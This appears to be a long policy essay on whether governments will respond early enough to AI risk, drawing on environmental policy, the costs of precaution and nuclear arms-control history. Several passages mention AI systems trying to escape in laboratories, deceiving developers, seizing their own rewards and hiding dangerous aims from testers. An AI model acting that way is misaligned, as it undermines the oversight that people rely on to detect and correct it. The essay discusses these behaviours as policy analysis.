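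In *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, Olson and Rejeski (2018) argue almost the reverse of Adams's law, that a threat's slowness can be part of the problem. They say acid rain and ozone damage emerged fairly quickly, whereas most of the worst environmental problems build up through changes too small to notice. By one estimate they cite, soil erosion has removed about half the world's topsoil in 150 years, yet it has never become an urgent political issue. Political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average, so an official who spends money to prevent a slow disaster will rarely still be in office when it would have struck.

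Olson and Rejeski also blame the human brain, which they say evolved to react to dangers that are sudden, certain, simple and intended by somebody. Influenza sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year and causes little alarm, but a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that killed 40 would dominate the news. This explanation is speculative and can't account for the slow problems that do get attention, but the contrast is still useful for thinking about AI. Leaders may well react to misuse, which is deliberate and could happen suddenly. They may be less likely to react to loss of control, which is uncertain, complicated and unintended.

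Even real alarm may not last. Olson and Rejeski describe the "issue-attention cycle", which the political scientist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 after watching environmental issues rise and fall. A dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem. People then learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and they lose interest. A visible signal from AI would be most useful to governments that had a measure ready to pass before people learned what they would have to give up.

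### Which signals have appeared

Muehlhauser's second reason was that he put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals at more than 10 percent. This is a modest disagreement with the optimists, because it still allows an almost 90 percent chance of visible signals. Even if that chance were 90 percent, elites would need about a three-in-four chance of acting on the signals, and their measures about a three-in-four chance of being enough, for the whole argument to be more likely right than wrong.

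By 2026 the prediction that AI would give visible signals had largely come true. AI passed through years of weaker but useful systems, as the optimists expected, and governments grew more concerned, as Christiano had said they would. AI systems misbehaved in laboratories and then in real incidents. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that we are already seeing warning signs, such as AI systems that try to escape in the lab but don't come close to succeeding.

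The prediction that researchers would understand why their systems worked was much less accurate. Soares describes modern AI as "grown rather than crafted", because developers train a system without designing the drives it ends up with. Salamon's expectation of plenty of time has also held up poorly. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10 percent, partly because he expected people to have much more time, he hoped 40 or 50 years, to build movements and prepare. By 2023 his estimate was 20 or 25 percent, depending on the day.

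Shulman still thought governments would respond much better if they knew how large the risk was. He argued that if AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, taking a few years over the most dangerous stage instead of a few months is "just a clear win" for every major power. He was enthusiastic about experiments that show AI systems deceiving their developers or seizing control of their own rewards. Such evidence would give each government more reason to slow down and more reason to believe that its rivals wanted to, since they would be looking at the same facts.

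But AI could hide the evidence that it is dangerous. Developers reward systems for appearing friendly and honest, so a system with other aims would learn to appear that way too. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would give an AI a real opportunity to take over, so researchers have to use imitations or smaller versions. Shulman thought concealment would be hard to keep up, because the system would have to perform well under constant testing without ever revealing its aims, and developers would train away any slip they caught. But because of that training, a minister who saw fewer alarming results each year could not easily tell whether developers had removed the bad motive or only the signs of it.

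### Some measures and enough measures

Muehlhauser's remaining reason was that the safety measures elites took would probably be insufficient. In the argument for hope, "measures" can mean anything from a joint statement to an enforced limit, so governments could take the measures optimists predicted and still fail.

Their early response fits this description. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven frontier AI companies to commit voluntarily to safer practices. That November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An article in Lawfare describes both as part of a growing consensus and argues that the next generation of models may be dangerous enough to need targeted regulation. The optimists can fairly count both as responses to visible signals, but they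 were not preventive action, because neither was binding.

Climate change followed a similar course over a longer period. Shulman noted that decades of research produced a firm scientific consensus and then increasing action, though less than would have been best, and that many Americans with political or financial reasons to look away still did. Half the ideal effort on a problem like climate change still prevents a good deal of harm, but the same share of effort against loss of control of AI could be worth much less if one dangerous system is enough to cause the catastrophe. Joy made a related point about Churchill's supposed remark that Americans always do the right thing after examining every alternative. He wrote that with technologies this powerful, leaving the right thing until last might mean losing the chance to do it.

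AI might help governments respond to AI risk. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Shulman pointed out that journalists, scientists, officials and voters all do mental work that AI could help with. If tests could show which systems gave reliably good advice, and anyone could check the results, politicians would find that advice harder to ignore. This strengthens the old claim that information improves over time, and it fits the 2013 idea of using early AI to make later AI safe. But people would first have to establish that a system is trustworthy before relying on it for advice about the dangers of AI.

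A government might also end its effort early because the effort was succeeding. Shulman expected that once safety work had cut the risk to 1 percent or 0.1 percent, people would round it to zero and go ahead. A government that accepted a separate 1 percent risk with each of ten new systems would run a total risk of nearly 10 percent. By then, though, rivals who had slowed down together would have had time to set up inspections and see each other keep their promises, which Shulman thought would make further cooperation easier.

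## The case that early prevention is the wrong standard

Optimists and pessimists about governments both ask whether leaders will act before AI causes a catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should mainly prepare society to cope with whatever AI does. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They argue people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as a worldview and a median forecast, so they accept that they could be wrong.

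### Why they expect time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use those products, which is slower. A sudden advance in methods need not speed up product development or adoption. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for AI fit the same pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

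They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't spotted the illness yet. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add their own limits, sometimes only after something goes wrong. Automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and regulators responded with new curbs on trading.

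Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control, arguing that an organisation gives a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights and robbed the shop, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass these early tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception. They call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

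They also call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because astronomers could settle the question by watching the asteroid years before it was due, whereas a deceptive AI could behave differently when researchers are watching.

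A policy suited to one future can do damage in another. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave thousands of businesses dependent on the same few models, so one flaw would expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical staff in government. They would also cautiously encourage companies to release models openly, while staying ready to change course.

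### Resilience instead of extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this account of AI's effect on jobs but not its account of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to do harm. Slow adoption therefore protects office workers' jobs much better than it protects power grids. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether anyone pays for the defence.

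Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Their main precedent for avoiding such measures is computer security. Fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by automated testing, have long worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools as attackers, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. They admit that the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down major shopping websites.

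The same essay describes the US government's attempt to restrict encryption. The government controlled exports, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting AI would gain much time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would use those months to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

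Governments have mostly neglected this work because it requires legislators to provide the money, agencies to cooperate, and officials to get warnings to thousands of small organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor say the US federal government is not known for being good at such things, which is why a single order restricting a few companies looks so tempting. This is awkward for the adaptation view, which also needs competent government. But it asks officials to do a larger number of less controversial things, and it can work even if some of them fail.

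By November the two had moved somewhat closer to their opponents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect a superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions rely on the obstacles and treat today's institutions as fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors belong to a third group, which expects AI to keep improving quickly and wants to reform the institutions that have to absorb it. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

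In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a fast takeoff and saw no need to plan for one. With Bommasani, they now intend to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning of its effects. This makes their position more cautious and easier to prove wrong.

### What a mistaken precaution can cost

Governments that act on a mistaken forecast can do harm, and economists have estimated some of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government closed several reactors immediately and set dates for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They used hourly records from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity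 mostly replaced the lost nuclear power, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. An earlier version of the study put these deaths at about 1,100 a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

The size of the cost is uncertain. The earlier version valued the pollution alone at $8.7 billion a year, which implies a total of roughly $12 billion, well above the range the economists later published. The benefit is also disputed, because closing a reactor removes a small chance of a terrible accident, and people disagree about how likely and how terrible that accident would be. Jarvis and colleagues answer that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to consider the closures worthwhile.

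The German case shows that a precaution against a dramatic danger can make an ordinary one worse. Something similar could happen with AI if a ban on capable models took away the tools that defenders use to find software flaws. The comparison is imperfect, because reactors were a familiar technology with decades of safety records.

Genetically modified crops are a closer match, since they were new to regulators. China certified an insect-resistant rice as safe in 2009 but did not let farmers grow it commercially. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* estimates that this cost the country about $12 billion a year until 2019. South Australia's ban on modified crops cost much less, an estimated $33 million over 14 years, according to *Genetic Modification for Agriculture*.

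The harm from a delay depends heavily on its length. For a modified cooking banana in Uganda, *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* puts the loss to consumers at about $35 million if approval is one year late and $293 million if it is ten years late. A temporary pause on AI could likewise do fairly little harm, provided governments actually lifted it.

It is hard to say how often governments overreact. The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of cases, titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, but most describe dangers that people ignored, as Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. That focus makes the collections a poor source for finding warnings that turned out to be wrong. One review looked for such false alarms in 88 cases and accepted only four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*,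 objected that the reviewers had used questionable criteria and counted very uncertain risks as real. The record therefore doesn't support a general presumption against acting early, though it gives good reason to ask what harm each measure would do if the forecast behind it were wrong.

### The wrong model to copy

A government can choose the wrong tools as well as make the wrong forecast. Horowitz and Kahn, who study military technology and AI policy, argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads officials to make this mistake. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They doubt chips can play that role for AI, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own.

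They also point out that even one old, crude warhead changes a country's standing in the world. AI's military and commercial value, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance, so there is no clear moment when a country "gets" AI that a policy could prevent. Officials who pursue such a policy may neglect the many bodies that already oversee products, loans and weapons testing and could also oversee AI.

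Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy organisations that set rules for technologies many people already use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA example supports the case for early prevention, perhaps more than they intend, because the agency makes companies show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they set this aside as unproven. People who worry about loss of control are mostly worried about that case.

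### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while they build the ability to regulate well at short notice. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that governments will have to oversee it in some way. Their argument depends most on the last assumption. A capable regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits until it needs one will not have it in time.

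The proposal begins with getting information from AI developers. Under President Biden, the US government proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock want a similar rule, along with independent audits and protection for employees who report a serious danger even when their company has broken no law.

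They also want governments to hire more experts than they need now, including a reserve of people from industry to help in an emergency. Britain is ahead on this. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

Laws would have to be easy to update. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but its threshold would soon have been outdated. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass a new bill. Another option is a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular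 dangerous ability.

Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on these measures, because the sums are trivial next to what is at stake. Their critics worry that regulators with new powers will find excuses to use them. Partly in response, Winter and Bullock leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, which a government could turn against its political enemies. This is sensible, but it means that officials might see a danger clearly and have the right people to advise them, yet lack the legal authority to make a company stop. One of Bullock's readers raised the related difficulty of deciding when to use the option. Reporting rules and a larger staff will make that decision better informed, but somebody will still have to make it under the same pressures as before.

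*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how much preparation the US government had left to do. It describes three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own research until nobody can control the result. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights and people find a cheap way around the safeguards, which lets them use it to develop biological weapons. For each, the researchers asked whether officials would detect the threat, warn the right people and respond in time.

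Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every stage. Companies had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not something alarming that an engineer noticed during ordinary work. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why an AI system that was good at AI research threatened national security. The government's national preparedness report did not mention AI. The researchers recommended regular interviews with company researchers, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside the companies and emergency drills. They worked from invented scenarios and did not put officials through an exercise, so the study is better evidence about missing procedures than about how people would perform in a crisis.

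The reporting rules that they considered a useful first step no longer exist. Newer laws in Europe and some American states require companies to report certain incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that these laws could miss serious ones. Its main example is a July 2026 break-in in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

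### If the first failure is the last

Resilience helps only if people can recover from the first serious failure, as they did in cybersecurity and financial markets. Proponents of the harder-test argument doubt that people could recover after an AI system had escaped human control. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

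The first emergency in the 2024 study shows how this could happen without AI spreading slowly through the economy, because the company that builds the system is also its first user. The company doesn't need hospitals or banks to adopt the technology, and it has a strong commercial reason to give the system more and more of its research. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's dangers come mainly from its use in the world rather than its development, but this view is least convincing when the developer is also the user. They could fairly answer that an escaped system would still have to get past well-defended networks and DNA screening, but only if someone had put those defences in place by then.

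Some decisions also cannot be reversed. Wasil and colleagues stress that nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them. A government that encourages open release while staying "ready to change course" can stop only future releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor counter that restrictions can fail too, and that a country that has relied on them will be badly exposed when someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. This is a strong reason to build defences whatever else a government does, but a weaker reason to reject restrictions. A government can do both, and a few months' delay helps a country more if it is using the time to prepare.

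A government that did nothing until after a disaster would fail by either side's standard. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as action taken before harm occurs, and Winter and Bullock warn that a government that starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should also restrict developers in advance.

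### What evidence would decide it

The most important evidence concerns whether AI can take over AI research. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If the gap persists, governments probably have as much time as proponents of adaptation expect. If agents begin to produce good research and each generation of models arrives faster than the last, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy will offer little protection. One set of tests cannot settle this, because models change within months.

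Narayanan and Kapoor themselves named another measure in 2025, which is how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks. Their forecast would be in doubt if banks, hospitals or armies let AI make high-stakes decisions before regulators had time to review its use.

Defenders can keep up with misuse if a typical hospital or electricity company can protect itself against a dangerous ability before that ability spreads from the best closed models to ones that anyone can download. If protection takes a year and the ability spreads in a few months, defenders fall further behind with each new model, and the case for restricting releases gets stronger.

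Evidence about loss of control is harder to interpret, because a dangerous system might hide its aims. Researchers could make progress by training models to hide a goal and checking whether other teams can find it. If detection kept working as models became more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good grounds for calling deception an engineering problem. If it began to fail, governments would have a reason to restrict the next generation of models without waiting for a disaster.

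## What the nuclear record shows

The harder-test argument depends on the historical claims that leaders could see the nuclear danger and that they narrowly managed it. American leaders learned the essentials before the bombing of Hiroshima. But some of the worst effects surprised even the experts, and the nuclear powers accepted no substantial binding limit until 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima.

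### Warnings before Hiroshima

MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study in which Katja Grace checked the story that the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. Szilard did foresee them. He realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than any other, and he secretly patented the idea in 1934. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it. Szilard later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that splitting atoms release. Several governments started weapons programmes as a result.

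In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but Grace concluded that it probably did not cause the later rush to build the weapon. The government eventually acted on the news by building the bomb. Warnings about what would happen once the bomb existed got a much worse reception.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944, and Roosevelt that August, to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating controls before an arms race began. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

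Harry Truman received a similar warning on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after succeeding Roosevelt as president. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that a small nation, or even a group, might one day build an atomic bomb in secret and use it suddenly. In *Memo of Discussion with Truman*, Stimson (1945) added that "civilization might be completely destroyed".

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory predicted in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, because they believed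 other countries would trust the United States more if it had held back from using it in war.

James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note that in effect argued for a warning shot, objecting that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. In July, Szilard and 69 co-signers warned in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that if rival powers held the bomb without controls, cities everywhere would face "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Truman did not see the petition before Hiroshima.

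The scientists predicted the arms race better than the chances of stopping it. Franck and colleagues thought that every country would want an agreement and that only a lack of trust stood in the way, but Stalin did not want one.

### The Baruch Plan

About ten months after Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed international control of atomic energy. The proposal began as a report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought inspections alone would never be enough. It wanted a UN authority to own every uranium mine, run every dangerous plant and do its own advanced research, so that its staff could recognise new threats. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

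Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators to it and removed the right of Security Council members to veto that punishment. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Soviet diplomats proposed instead that countries first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months, and that the veto remain. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

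Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. American officials could not be confident of Soviet compliance without wide access to Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders feared that such access would help an attacker find their plants. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race. Most American officials weren't very worried about one either, because they expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946 the Americans had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union had similar motives.

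This counts against the idea that a shock and an easily understood danger are enough to produce agreement. Both governments knew what the bomb had done to two cities, but neither would accept being the more vulnerable side while controls came into force. The episode also gives optimists some support, since officials in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can become official policy after a crisis, though support for them may be cynical or short-lived.

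### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 was another shock, and it pushed American policy away from restraint. A committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that fuses light atoms. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that the members thought the weapon unnecessary and morally problematic. Truman went ahead in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955.

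Truman did not make this decision out of ignorance. People who understood the weapon well had clearly advised him against it, but he also had to consider that the Soviet Union might build one whatever he did. Soviet physicists were already working on it. The two countries had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons between them in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Castle Bravo and fallout

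On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. They got 15 million, because a form of lithium they had assumed would do nothing took part in the reaction. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission later acknowledged that the test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

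Scientists had known about fallout since the first test in 1945, but few people outside the weapons programmes realised that one bomb could poison such a large area. Franck and colleagues had measured the danger in square miles of city destroyed by the blast. Bravo is also an exception to Yudkowsky's claim that scientists can calculate a bomb's power before they set it off, because it was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

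After the accident, people who had never thought about nuclear strategy could see the danger. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and protests spread to many countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. A binding but only partial ban came nine years after Bravo.

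### Learning to detect tests

One reason for the delay was that neither side could be sure of catching the other cheating. People had to build the means of detecting nuclear tests, sometimes against resistance. In the late 1940s many American policymakers were so confident of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The programme went ahead over their objections, and in 1949 its aircraft collected radioactive particles from a Soviet test.

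Underground tests were harder to identify, since they may release no debris into the air and they shake the ground much as a small earthquake does. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of monitoring stations. New American data soon suggested that the scientists had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. In response, the US government spent heavily on seismology, until then a small field, and paid for more than 100 standard seismographs around the world. It also built satellites that could detect nuclear explosions from space.

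Soviet leaders resisted Western inspectors for decades. Summerscales writes that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually ended the deadlock by letting each side watch the other from a distance. Inspectors also needed new instruments. In the mid-1960s Bob Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked at the IAEA, set up a programme to develop devices that measure nuclear material without damaging it. IAEA inspectors still train at Los Alamos to use them.

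Research can therefore make it easier for one country to check another's promises. An agreement that would have needed intrusive inspections in 1946 could rely on distant sensors by the 1960s, because governments had paid for the research. This weakens the claim that AI is a harder test because nobody can verify limits on it today. But the engineers could measure particles and tremors, and dangerous AI development may not produce such reliable signals.

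### The missile crisis and the treaties

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the crisis ended after thirteen days when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Allison recalls in *The National Insecurity of AI* that Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Both leaders understood what such a war would do, but they lacked important facts. American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

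The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. American negotiators had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev had offered no more than three. The two sides got around the disagreement by leaving underground tests out. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory. It ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the nuclear powers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

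The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer to preventive action. Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, and governments negotiated the treaty when only five countries had tested a bomb. Today nine have nuclear weapons, and Allison counts 185 that have renounced them. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, so the treaty may not account for the whole difference. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some scholars argue that sharing civilian nuclear technology under the treaty led countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

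The treaty also required much less of the states that already had the bomb. Trager says arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The superpowers did limit their arsenals in 1972, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States.

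| Agreement | Year signed | Years after the first bomb | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 14 | Nuclear explosions in Antarctica |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries |
| SALT I agreements | 1972 | 27 | American and Soviet long-range missiles and missile defences |
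| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 42 | An entire class of American and Soviet missiles, which both sides destroyed |

The first binding limit on nuclear weapons came 14 years after Hiroshima, if the 1959 ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica counts. Nobody was planning to fight there, so a fairer figure is 18 years, counting to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

### Nuclear winter

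One of the gravest dangers of nuclear war went almost unnoticed for the first 37 years of the nuclear age. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the resulting fires could block much of the sunlight over large parts of the world. The next year a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that the cold this caused, which became known as nuclear winter, could ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists have argued ever since about how severe it would be. If the more severe estimates are right, famine could kill more people than the explosions, including people in countries that took no part in the war.

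By then the United States and the Soviet Union were near the peak of an arms race that produced well over 50,000 weapons. Their military planners had spent decades preparing for nuclear war without accounting for this effect. The harder-test argument is right that anyone could understand what a bomb did to a city, but that was only part of the danger.

Research on nuclear winter may have changed policy. The Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* describes fear of nuclear winter as one of the driving forces behind American and Russian arsenal cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him. But it is hard to tell how much difference the research made, because the Cold War was ending at the same time and the Soviet economy was in trouble.

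Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, researchers at Stanford, think nuclear winter is a better model for AI than nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), they describe AI as a disruption to global systems whose effects spread in uncertain and complicated ways. Their examples of effects that have already begun are disinformation, polarisation and damage to democratic debate. They also warn that treating AI as a sudden, total threat could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a similar idea, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a modest shock causes it to collapse permanently.

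Harm of this kind would give leaders no event like Hiroshima to respond to, but it would also make AI more like nuclear weapons, which also posed a hidden danger. Governments got through the decades before 1982 without managing that danger, because they didn't know it existed. The comparison doesn't settle whether people could also lose control of an AI system quickly, which is a separate danger.

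### Shared interests between enemies

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, gives the most encouraging account of the nuclear record. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as a mortal threat and would have liked to be the only country with the bomb. Since neither could be, each preferred that only the two of them have it or, failing that, as few others as possible. They therefore had a common interest in stopping its spread.

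The United States and the Soviet Union also had a common interest in preventing an unauthorised launch. The United States developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, that stopped anyone from using a weapon without the president's authority. Once both countries had large arsenals, each was safer if the other kept its weapons locked, and Trager says the Americans shared the technology with the Soviet Union. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of the SALT I agreements, each side accepted limits on its missile defences in exchange for limits on the other's.

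The nuclear record is a good reply to Miller's story of an AI race between rivals who cannot enforce an agreement. The superpowers reached several agreements without having to trust each other's intentions, because they could check compliance or because each side wanted to comply anyway.

But these agreements came after both sides had built the weapon. Allison quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The nearest exception is the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its own program. Nuclear history therefore offers more support for rules about how rivals handle dangerous AI than for an agreement never to build it.

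### Near misses and luck

Several times, people came close to using nuclear weapons because of an error or a misunderstanding. During the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to force it to the surface. The sailors did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

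Somebody caught the mistake in each of these incidents, which could mean that the safeguards worked. But Petrov relied partly on instinct, and Arkhipov happened to be aboard that submarine. Safeguards that depend on the right person being on duty have not reduced the danger to a safe level.

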